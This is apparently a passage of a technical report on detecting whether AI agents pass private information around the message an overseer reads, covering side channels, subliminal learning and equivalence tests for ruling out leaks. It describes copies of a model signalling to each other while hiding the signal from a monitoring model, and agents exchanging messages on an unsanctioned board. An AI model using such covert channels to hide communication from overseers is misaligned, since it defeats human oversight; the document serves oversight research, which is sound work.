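With 16 possible secrets, the tester computes the message's probability 16 times, once with each secret in the sender's context. If the sender writes a sentence 3% of the time when the object is large and 1% when it is small, the object is large in 75% of the runs with that sentence. The redrawn sizes follow the same proportion. A receiver that infers the size from the wording therefore doesn't trigger a false alarm for a bypass, even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

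This calculation must reproduce how the sender wrote the message, including its prompt and sampling settings. If the sender reasons privately before writing, p(m | x) is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced, which the tester can only approximate. Another model's probabilities may be good enough for the summary estimates of He and colleagues, but here they could make the test invalid. The calculation must also include shared inputs. In the shared-bit example, a tester who left out W would redraw X as a coin toss and find a bypass that doesn't exist.

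*Panning for Gold* lists the amount of computation as a major limitation, because the tester has to recompute the score many times. This is fast when the score is a count of matches, but slow when it requires retraining a predictor for every redraw. The tester can avoid retraining by training the predictor once on separate runs. The number of redraws also determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.01 with 99 redraws.

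### Two limits on what data can show

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can guarantee a large lower bound from a modest sample. They consider any method whose lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Given N independent samples, at least 50, such a method will with at least 96% probability report no more than

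2 ln N + 5 nats

For 1,000 samples, this limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. As in the birthday problem, 1,000 records with no repeats might come from a source with an unlimited number of values, but they could also come from one with only about 150 million, whose entropy is at most about 27 bits. To certify the 166 bits that ten tokens could carry, a tester would need about 10²⁴ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the general result that the sample has to grow exponentially with the information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a proof that had suggested MINE could do better.

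The theorem concerns ordinary mutual information, but it also applies to conditional mutual information, because the two are equal when the message never changes. Accurate estimates are still possible in practice. McAllester and Stratos recommend subtracting two estimated entropies, which gives no guarantee but produced realistic values in their experiments. The limit also applies only when the tester knows nothing about the distribution. If the tester knows that the secret has 16 equally likely values, the conditional mutual information can be at most 4 bits, well below the ceiling even for 50 samples.

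The other limit is on testing whether the conditional mutual information is zero, which means testing for conditional independence. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this is impossible in general when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution with conditional independence, it also raises an alarm at most 5% of the time for any distribution without conditional independence, so it is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

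A continuous value never repeats, so the tester can't find two runs with the same value to compare. Any link between the secret and the action might arise because the fine detail of the conditioning variable encodes the secret. Text messages are discrete, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but long messages rarely repeat and cause much the same difficulty. Information that appears to bypass the message could always be encoded in its wording.

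Shah and Peters identify two exceptions. If the conditioning variable has only a few values, the tester can run an ordinary independence test at each value and combine the results. If the distribution of the secret given the message is known, the tester can use the conditional randomisation test.

When neither exception applies, they propose predicting the secret from the message and, separately, the action from the message. The test multiplies the two prediction errors in each run and checks whether the average product is far from zero. It is valid if both predictions are accurate enough, but it can miss effects that cancel. For example, if a receiver picks the leaked size after "red" and the opposite size after "blue", the average product is zero when both messages are equally common.

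Randomly assigned secrets with few possible values ease both limits. The number of values caps the information, and the tester knows the secret's distribution because a program draws the secret. If the tester also delivers saved messages regardless of the secret, p(x | m) equals p(x), so the tester doesn't need a model of the sender's writing and can repeat each message as often as needed. For instance, with five saved messages and 200 runs of each, a program can toss a coin for the size in every run, and the tester can compare the receiver's choices across sizes separately for each message.

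The results cover only the facts the program randomised and the messages the tester saved. For example, a test that randomises only object sizes can miss a leak of the object's owner or the date on the file.

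## Shared inputs and shared weights as routes around the message

A test with a fresh secret can show that the secret reached the receiver by some route other than the message, but not which one. To find the route, the tester has to consider every connection between the two agents. Some connections can deliver the sender's private context, while others only make the agents behave alike. The two kinds are easy to confuse because in both cases the receiver's action matches something the sender knew.

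A connection can carry a fresh secret only if it changes after the tester draws the secret, in a way that depends on the secret, and the receiver can detect the change.

| Route | Can it carry a fresh secret? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common prompt or document | Not if the text was final before the draw | Both agents read the same company handbook |
| Memory and files | Yes, if the sender can write where the receiver reads | The sender saves its notes in a shared folder |
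| Tools and their side effects | Yes, if using the tool leaves a visible trace | A search tool shows how many calls remain today |
| Timing | Yes, if the receiver can tell when things happen | Longer contracts take longer to summarise |
| Feedback from the environment | Yes, if the sender's actions affect it | Both agents learn whether the last order failed |
| Common training | Not if training ended before the draw | Both agents are copies of one model |

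A shared prompt fails the test in the first row if a program fills in part of it after the draw, for example with a list of recently opened files.

Side effects of tools are harder to spot because nobody designed them as channels. Suppose the sender makes two search calls for a large object and one for a small object. If the receiver can see how many calls remain, it can work out the size without reading the sender's notes. Timing can also leak the size, although a program can prevent this by delivering every message a fixed time after the task starts.

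The tester should check both the design and what each agent can actually read and change, because a diagram that shows two agents as separate can be wrong. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

### Feedback that depends on everyone

Feedback can connect agents that never address each other. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't send messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

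Agents that all follow the same rule tend to get stuck. If all ten start by guessing 25 and keep halving the remaining range, the sum of their guesses is always a multiple of ten, so they can hit only about 10% of the targets from 0 to 500. To do better, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent also had a persona, and 200 in which the agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might guess. The success rates didn't differ significantly. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's error in the next round. After corrections for trends over time and for chance, this measure was about zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴).

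Other measures give less clear results. One measures the information about the agents' next guesses that two agents' current guesses provide only in combination. It was significant in 37% of the plain groups and 44% of those with personas, but in only 18% of those told to think about the others. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and corrected for how agents would behave if they ignored each other, only the condition in which agents were told to think about the others passed. Riedl acknowledges that these quantities are hard to estimate and that the results come from a single task.

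The game doesn't isolate the agents, because each guess is part of the total and can affect the feedback that every other agent receives. While the game continues, the feedback has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit per round about the guesses and the target together.

With fewer unknowns, this feedback can reveal a whole secret. Suppose two agents play and both know the target. One has a secret number from 1 to 16 and guesses it every round. The other can choose its guesses so that each round of feedback halves the range of possible secrets, and so find the number in at most four rounds. In Riedl's game, the feedback reveals much less about any one agent, because no agent knows the target and nine other guesses affect the total.

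Agents can still affect one another through shared feedback when they are told that they are isolated. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version of the game in which the prompt says that agents cannot communicate, but the feedback depends on all their guesses.

Winning the game doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other. In 7,150 preliminary groups of 3 to 15 agents, Riedl found that raising the randomness of the model's output from the lowest setting to the highest increased the odds of success by about 50%. Random differences between agents may therefore explain some of the successes. According to The Decoder's *A new information-theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work*, only about one in ten groups of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, which is close to what ten identical guessers would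 achieve.

### Why fixed weights can't carry a fresh secret

Two copies of one model share billions of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and uses to compute its output. It may seem that the copies could use this common background to exchange information without a message. For a fresh secret X, they can't, and the argument has four premises:

1. The weights, θ, stopped changing before the tester drew the secret.
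2. The draw was random, so the secret doesn't depend on the weights or on anything else that existed before it.
3. Only the sender sees the secret, and nothing the receiver reads depends on it except the message.
4. The receiver's action depends only on its weights, its other inputs W, the message M and its own random choices.

The first two premises imply that I(X; θ) = 0, meaning the weights carry no information about the secret. If the tester withholds the message or delivers a fixed one, nothing that determines the receiver's action depends on the secret, so the action is independent of it too. The receiver will then name one of 16 equally likely secrets correctly 1/16 of the time on average, no matter how similar it is to the sender.

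If the receiver gets the sender's real message, the premises imply that

I(X; A | M, W, θ) = 0

so anything the action reveals about the secret came through the message. When the sender reads the secret, its internal states for that run change, but the weights it shares with the receiver stay the same.

The weights are constant if the tester uses only one pair of models. If the tester pools runs from several pairs, the weights vary between runs and can act as a key for decoding messages, like the shared random bit. The tester therefore needs to analyze each pair separately.

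Shared weights can still reduce how much the sender has to write. Suppose 90% of the red objects in a public catalogue are large, and both agents learned this in training. The sender could write "red" for a large red object and mention the size only when the object is small. The receiver would always get the size right, even though messages about red objects would carry an average of only 0.47 bits about size, compared with 1 bit if both sizes were equally common. An overseer who didn't know the catalogue might read "red" and learn nothing about the size.

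A fresh secret removes this saving because it makes both sizes equally likely, so the sender has to distinguish them every time. Shared weights may still help the receiver understand an ambiguous or oddly worded message. In that case the information leaks through the message rather than bypassing it, and the receiver still can't exceed the limit set by the number of possible messages.

### Agreement without communication

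Models often agree without exchanging messages. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave 28 multiple-choice questions to more than 20 models. People in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The instructions were either to pick an option, to guess what a partner would choose, or to choose the same option as the partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

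The researchers scored agreement as the probability that two randomly selected answers are the same, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice would score about 1. The table shows the average scores for people and for two groups of large models, pooled within each family.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, choose the same | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
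| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, choose the same | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The Llama models agreed nearly as often when they were just picking an option as when they were trying to match a partner, while people agreed much less when just picking. The models' agreement therefore seems to come mostly from shared habits rather than from reasoning about a partner. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120b, which often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option on the list.

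Models from the same family agreed with each other more than models from different families did. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions, except when the instruction was only to pick.

This matters when a tester lets a language model invent the secret, because the second premise then fails. On a five-option question, a score of 2.21 means that two answers match 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. If one model picked the secret and another from its family guessed it, a 44% match rate would look like a serious leak even though no information had passed between them. Choosing the secret with a random number generator avoids this problem.

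The order of a list can also create agreement. If both agents see the options in the same order and tend to pick the first one, their choices will match because of a shared input. Giving each agent its own random order removes this cause.

Shared habits can also mislead a human reader. One Nottingham question asked participants to choose among winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match a partner overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. If a sender wrote "take the obvious prize", the receiver might understand that it meant chocolate while a human overseer expected money.

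### Isolated copies of one model

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether two copies of a model can use what they have in common to signal through ordinary text. The sender saw two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. The receiver, a separate copy with no shared memory, saw the words and descriptions and had to name the target. Both knew the rules.

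Each of the 300 word pairs counted as a success only if the receiver was right twice, once with each word as the target. Without the descriptions, no receiver could average more than 25%.

In one condition, the sender could write anything. In another, it had to hide its signal from an uninformed reader, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, flagged descriptions that revealed the target. The last column counts flagged trials as failures.

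| Model | No restrictions | Told to hide the signal | Flagged trials count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.00% | 96.33% | 91.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 65.00% | 64.00% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 96.33% | 53.67% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 24.00% | 23.33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00% | 8.67% | 4.67% |

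The first column is weaker evidence about shared weights than the other two, because senders often stated the target outright. At least one model could usually reach an isolated copy of itself through text that another model didn't flag. The other models may still have this ability despite their low scores, because some attempts failed when the model ran out of tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up its limit of 2,500 tokens while still deciding what to write.

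Shirnin and Kudelya also paired three of the models with each other on 30 word pairs. In the six combinations of different models, the receiver succeeded on 40% to 83% of the word pairs, or 62% on average. Copies of the same model succeeded on 100%, but only because the researchers selected word pairs on which each model had already succeeded with its own copy, which exaggerates the advantage of shared weights. The cross-model scores suggest that some of what makes the signals work is common to several model families.

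These findings are consistent with the argument about fixed weights, because the target reached the receiver through the descriptions. The sender and receiver were also trying to signal, and the researchers warn against assuming that models do this in ordinary tasks such as summarising.

### When the weights change after the draw

The first premise fails if the receiver keeps learning. For example, a company might train next month's receiver on this month's logs. If the sender's private context affected those logs, it can affect the new weights, and the receiver may later act on it without any message.

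Filtering the logs for obvious references may not prevent this. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. A "teacher" model gets an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats.
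2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any continuation that contains more than numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal much more often than before. The instruction was part of the teacher's private context, so private context can affect another agent's later behaviour through this route. This route could carry a fresh secret if the tester chose the animal at random before training. With 16 equally likely animals, the choice would contain 4 bits, spread over thousands of training examples.

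Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were unrelated. Their theory helps explain why. Under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change, even if the output is about something else.

Later work partly supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to transfer three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in each direction. In four of the six cases, students named the animal less often than the untrained model did. In the other two, the rate rose by 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required because the student needs the same internal links between the trait and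 the unusual numbers.

However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weaker transfer between unrelated models. They used small models and many training settings, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

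| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
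| Pythia and OLMo paired | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than chance would explain. Shared starting weights therefore make the effect much stronger but don't seem to be necessary. A tester who chooses a receiver from another family reduces the risk of transfer but doesn't eliminate it.

The effect is also sensitive to the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In one setting, students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the rate fell to 12.9%. A tester who checks for the trait under only one prompt could easily miss it.

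Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights, and concluded that it is an artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so that conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

It is also unclear how visible the signal is. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies but in no meaningful order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, so counting the numbers might reveal much of the signal there. In OLMo models, it preserved only 5% to 36%. Other work suggests that the signal is concentrated at particular positions in the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues removed most of the transfer by ignoring, during training, the small number of tokens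 at which teachers with different traits would have made different predictions.

All of this requires training on the teacher's output, so it doesn't affect a receiver with fixed weights that only reads a message. The message may still contain other kinds of hidden signals.

Weights can also depend on the secret if the system chooses which model to run. For example, it might send contracts in German to one receiver and contracts in English to another. Each model's weights are fixed, but the choice of model reveals the contract's language. To satisfy the argument's premises, the tester has to choose the receiver before drawing the secret.

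### Telling the routes apart

The simplest way to rule out shared files, memory and prompts is to reset them before the receiver runs. The tester saves a copy of everything the receiver can read, draws the secret, runs the sender, restores the saved copy and then delivers only the message to the receiver. If the receiver still acts on parts of the secret that the message omits, it must have got them through a channel the copy didn't cover, such as timing or an outside service, or from hidden signals in the message. Delivering a fixed message instead rules out hidden signals.

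The tester can look for the shared input responsible by removing inputs one at a time, but this can miss a leak if two inputs reveal the same fact. Adding inputs one at a time can miss a leak if two inputs reveal the fact only in combination. In the coloured-box example, suppose the message gives only the colour. If a shared folder and a tool log each reveal the size, the receiving agent can still learn it when either one is removed. If the folder instead contains an encrypted note giving the size and the log contains the key, adding just one of them does not reveal the size.

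| What the receiver can read besides the message | Score if either input is enough | Score if it needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Folder and log | 100% | 100% |
| Folder only | 100% | 50% |
| Log only | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

Removing a single input has no effect in the first system, and neither does adding a single input in the second. Testing every combination of inputs finds both leaks, and five shared inputs require only 32 conditions. As with messages, replacing an input with a realistic one from another run is better than deleting it.

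Feedback needs a similar control. In a game like Riedl's, the tester could give one agent feedback recorded from another group. The feedback would still look plausible, but the agent's partners could no longer affect it through their guesses. Any remaining similarity between the agent and its partners would have to come from shared instructions, shared training or some other route.

Replacing the receiver with a model from another family helps identify conventions that come from shared training. If the new receiver scores lower with the same saved messages, it may be missing something that the original receiver found in the wording, or it may be worse at the task. To check, the tester can state the secret plainly in the new receiver's prompt. If the new receiver then does as well as the original, the two models probably differ in how they read the sender's messages.

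Switching the receiver to a different model family doesn't help much if receivers from both families score above chance without a message. Weights that were fixed before a random secret was drawn can't explain that score, so the tester should look for a shared input, an error in the random draw, or training that continued after the draw.

To test whether training passes information to the receiver, the tester can randomly assign different secrets to two groups of senders and train a separate copy of the receiver on each group's logs. Each copy then answers questions about the secret without receiving a message. If, over many random assignments, each copy's answers favour the secret of the senders whose logs it trained on, the training carried that information.

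## Showing that a remaining effect is negligible

If a tester blocks the message and resets everything the agents share, a receiver with no bypass can only guess a fresh secret. Its score will still rarely equal chance exactly, because the number of lucky guesses varies between tests. The tester therefore has to show that any real effect is too small to matter.

Suppose the secret has four equally likely values, so chance is 25%, and the receiver is right in 26 of 100 trials. This score is not significantly different from chance, but it doesn't rule out a bypass. If a bypass delivered the secret in a tenth of trials, the expected score would be 32.5%, and an ordinary significance test with 100 trials would miss it more than half of the time.

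This mistake is common in other fields. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of those articles based the claim on a non-significant result.

One apparent remedy is to check that the test had enough power, or probability of detecting an effect that matters. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) examined this method in drug trials, where a company must show that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. Researchers declared the versions equivalent if they found no significant difference and estimated the power to be at least 80%.

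Schuirmann showed that a more precise study can fail this rule when a less precise one passes. In one example, differences of up to 20 units were acceptable. An observed difference of 10 units counted as equivalent with a standard error of 6, but not with a standard error of 2. (The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance.) The more precise study leaves little doubt that the true difference is below 20, yet it fails because the observed difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

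### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann instead recommended a procedure that assumes the effect is large unless the data rule this out. Let δ be the receiver's true score minus chance, and d the same difference in the sample.

1. Choose an equivalence margin m, the effect size below which an effect counts as negligible. Here it is 3 percentage points, so the negligible range is 22% to 28%.
2. State two hypotheses to reject: δ ≤ −m and δ ≥ m.
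3. Measure how far the result is from each limit in standard errors (SE), which gives (d + m) / SE and (m − d) / SE.
4. If both numbers are above 1.645, reject both hypotheses and conclude that δ lies between −m and m.

With the value 1.645, each test is wrong at most 5% of the time in large samples. The tester doesn't have to correct for running two tests, because both must pass. As *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains, two events can't happen together more often than either happens alone.

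Suppose the tester runs 2,000 trials and the receiver is right in 512 of them, or 25.6%. The standard error is √(0.256 × 0.744 / 2,000), or 0.98 points. The result is 3.7 standard errors above the lower limit and 2.5 below the upper limit, so it passes both tests.

The two tests both pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, so it is quicker to check the interval. Here it is 25.6% plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or 24.0% to 27.2%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

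Lakens combines this check with the ordinary test for a difference, which uses a 95% interval. There are four possible outcomes.

| Trials | Score | 90% interval | Detectably different from 25%? | Inside 22% to 28%? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25.6% | 24.0% to 27.2% | No | Yes | Negligible |
| 2,000 | 29.0% | 27.3% to 30.7% | Yes | No | Present |
| 100 | 26.0% | 18.8% to 33.2% | No | No | Undecided |
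| 20,000 | 25.8% | 25.3% to 26.3% | Yes | Yes | Detectable, but below the margin |

The result in the third row is inconclusive, although its score is almost the same as the first row's. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the normal approximation behind such intervals is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact interval would be about as wide here, so the result would still be inconclusive.

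In the last row, the effect is small but the evidence for it is good. If the tester drew the secrets properly, some route other than the message carries them to the receiver. An overseer may accept a leak of this size, but can't claim that the message is the only route.

Scores below chance matter too, because a receiver that avoids the right answer more often than chance must have learned something about it. Lakens allows a test against only one limit when an effect in the other direction doesn't matter, but a search for a bypass has to test against both the upper and lower limits.

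The undecided outcome is common in practice. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between language models and compressed versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. With a two-point margin, 121 comparisons passed the equivalence test, 390 showed a detectable difference, and 1,207 did neither. These counts add up to 11 more than the total, so 11 comparisons must have both passed the test and shown a detectable difference smaller than the margin.

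### Choosing a margin

Schuirmann leaves the choice of margin to medical experts rather than statisticians, because it depends on what difference would matter to patients. For a bypass, it helps to convert the margin into the share of runs in which the bypass works. If chance is 25%, a bypass that always works adds 75 points to the score, so a three-point margin allows one that works in 4% of runs.

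A tester can base the margin on a claimed benefit, as Cheng and colleagues did when they took their 2.8-point margin from the gain that a system's developers reported. Such a margin suits a dispute about whether messages explain that gain, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim because a leak too rare to affect a benchmark score could still reveal a password.

For safety, an overseer should set the margin according to how much harm they can tolerate. If a bypass is acceptable in at most 1% of runs, the margin for the four-valued secret is 0.75 percentage points. The overseer also has to consider how often the system will run, because if each message has an independent 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 messages is 63%.

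Small margins are expensive. To pass 80% of the time when there is no bypass at all, the test needs about

n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × 0.433 / m]²

trials, where m is a fraction and 0.433 is the standard deviation of a single guess with a 25% chance of being right. That is about 1,800 trials for a margin of 3 points, 16,000 for 1 point and 28,500 for 0.75 points. The formula is the one Lakens gives, adapted to a comparison with a known rate of chance.

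Singh's version for comparing two models uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which is right for a single one-sided test. But when the true difference is zero, a result can fail on either side, so Singh's sample sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80% and should be nearly 40% larger. Singh's formula does show that the sample size needed to compare two conditions depends on how often individual answers change between them, not on how hard the questions are. The same applies when a tester compares the right message with a swapped one.

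When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably rule out. With 100 trials this is nearly 13 points, which corresponds to a bypass in 17% of runs. This margin reflects the limits of the test, but few overseers would call a remaining effect of that size negligible.

Another option is to base the margin on variation that people already accept. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does this when testing whether a language model can replace a human annotator, using how much human annotators differ from each other. The equivalent for agents would be how much a receiver's actions vary when nothing changes. But this would give an erratic receiver a wider margin than a consistent one, even though a leak does as much harm in both.

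The margin must also be smaller than the effect the test is supposed to exclude. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to argue that a model's preferences don't explain its results, but 5 points is also its threshold for a preference effect. The paper acknowledges that passing the test is compatible with an effect at that threshold. One of its comparisons also uses only three run averages per condition.

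### Why the margin comes first

A wide enough margin will contain any interval, so fitting inside a margin chosen after the results is little evidence that the remaining effect is negligible. For example, a tester who sees an interval of 24.0% to 27.2% can pass the test by choosing a margin of 3 points or fail it by choosing 2.

Singh's study shows how much the choice of margin can matter. Singh planned to use a two-point margin unless a claim stated its own. At first, Singh treated the largest difference each source reported as its margin, which raised the number of claims that seemed to rest on too few test questions from 1 of 12 to 5. Singh later withdrew this reading because a measured difference is a result rather than a standard set in advance. None of the 16 published equivalence claims in the final audit had stated a margin beforehand.

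A tester who didn't set a margin in advance can still report which effects the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, calculates the smallest margin that each result would pass and reports it as an exclusion bound, without claiming equivalence. It treats one result, from 33 cases, as inconclusive because the bound is so wide (0.427 standard deviations). *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its margin at 5 points but also reports results at 3 and 7, which helps readers who disagree about what is negligible.

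### Many tests

A tester will usually check several secrets and several possible routes. If there is no bypass, 20 independent tests for a difference, each with a 5% false alarm rate, still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeating the equivalence test creates the opposite problem, because one of many real leaks will eventually pass by luck.

Holm's correction for multiple tests requires the smallest of k p-values to be at most 0.05/k, the next at most 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. Once one test fails, all tests with larger p-values fail too. The two Mistral-Nemo results of Cheng and colleagues were inconclusive under this correction because their p-values were 0.033 and 0.046, and the smaller one had to be at most 0.025. The correction has to cover every test the tester ran. The software package *evalci* (2026) therefore includes all comparisons, so users can't correct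 only for the ones they decide to report.

No correction for multiple tests is necessary if the only claim is that every effect is negligible, because all the tests have to pass. But if ten independent tests each pass 80% of the time, all ten pass only 11% of the time, so each test needs a larger sample.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The 24.0% to 27.2% interval assumes 2,000 independent trials. A tester might instead run 100 tasks 20 times each. If the secret stays the same across a task's runs and the receiver gives the same answer every time, it is right in all 20 runs or in none. The 2,000 runs then provide no more information than 100 runs would, one per task.

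Drawing a new secret for every run prevents this, but a bypass may still depend on the task. For example, the receiver might open a shared folder only when a contract has an appendix. Twenty runs on one contract would measure how often the bypass works on that contract, but would give little evidence of how many other contracts trigger it.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a standard formula for the loss of information. The variance is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor of

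1 + ρ(r − 1)

where r is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 20 runs and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 2,000 runs are worth about 690 independent trials. The 90% interval widens to 22.9% to 28.3%, and the result changes from negligible to undecided.

The correction can be large on real benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. For repeated questions, Miller recommends averaging each question's runs first and calculating the standard error from those averages. Extra runs reduce only the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, they could remove at most two thirds of the variance, and only more questions reduced the rest. The test also needs enough separate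 tasks. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests that should raise false alarms 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

### A bypass used in one case out of a hundred

Suppose a receiver reads the sender's notes in 1% of cases and guesses in the rest. For the four-valued secret, its expected score is 25.75%, and a test with 2,000 trials and a three-point margin will find the effect negligible about three times in four. That finding is correct for the chosen margin, but the effect still matters if the 1% are the cases in which the receiver has permission to delete accounts.

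The effect on the average can be exactly zero. Suppose the secret is a size, large or small, and the receiver reads it in 1% of files. In those files, it picks the correct size when the file has an even number and the opposite size when the number is odd. If both kinds are equally common, the receiver's expected score is exactly 50%, and averaging more trials will not reveal the bypass. Singh found a similar cancellation in ordinary benchmarks. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

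A better test counts events that would almost never happen without a bypass. In the first example, the tester can replace the four-valued secret with a long random string and ask the receiver to repeat it. A guess will almost never match, so a single correct answer is strong evidence of a bypass.

If there are no matches in n independent trials, the tester can calculate how common the bypass could still be. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

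p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the short form, 3/n, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when n is above 30.

| Trials with no events | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Chance of missing a 1% bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% |
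| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Three hundred trials with a long string therefore support the same claim that required about 28,500 trials with four values. The string test would be weaker in the second example, because a receiver that deliberately gives a wrong answer produces no match.

The causal test can detect that bypass if the tester holds the message fixed, changes only the secret, and counts how often the receiver's action changes. Changes to the leaked size and changes to its opposite both count, so they can't cancel out. The count is easiest to interpret when identical runs give identical results, as Zhang and Emu report for their system. Otherwise the tester has to allow for the receiver's randomness.

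The choice of cases matters as much as their number. Suppose the receiver opens the sender's notes for every contract in German, and 1% of contracts are in German. A random sample of 300 contracts has a 5% chance of including no German contracts and so missing the bypass, though a single one would reveal it. A tester who suspects that language matters can sample each language separately and report the highest upper bound instead of the average. With ten languages, showing that the rate is below 1% in each takes 299 trials per language, or 2,990 in total, all without an event. If nobody knows what triggers the bypass, the cases should be a random sample of the system's real work, because the bound applies only to the kinds of cases sampled.

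Repeating the same tasks also weakens this bound. A tester might run 30 tasks ten times each, with a bypass that works in either every run of a task or none. If no event occurs in the 300 runs, the upper bound is then 9.5% rather than 1%, and the short form has to use the number of tasks instead of the number of runs.

A result of zero events also needs a tolerance fixed in advance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms in 20 components and calculates an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. This passed because the protocol had set the limit at 20%. The paper states that the evaluator may still raise false alarms and that the result doesn't cover new kinds of component. Likewise, a receiver that never names the secret may have misunderstood the question, so the test also needs a positive control.

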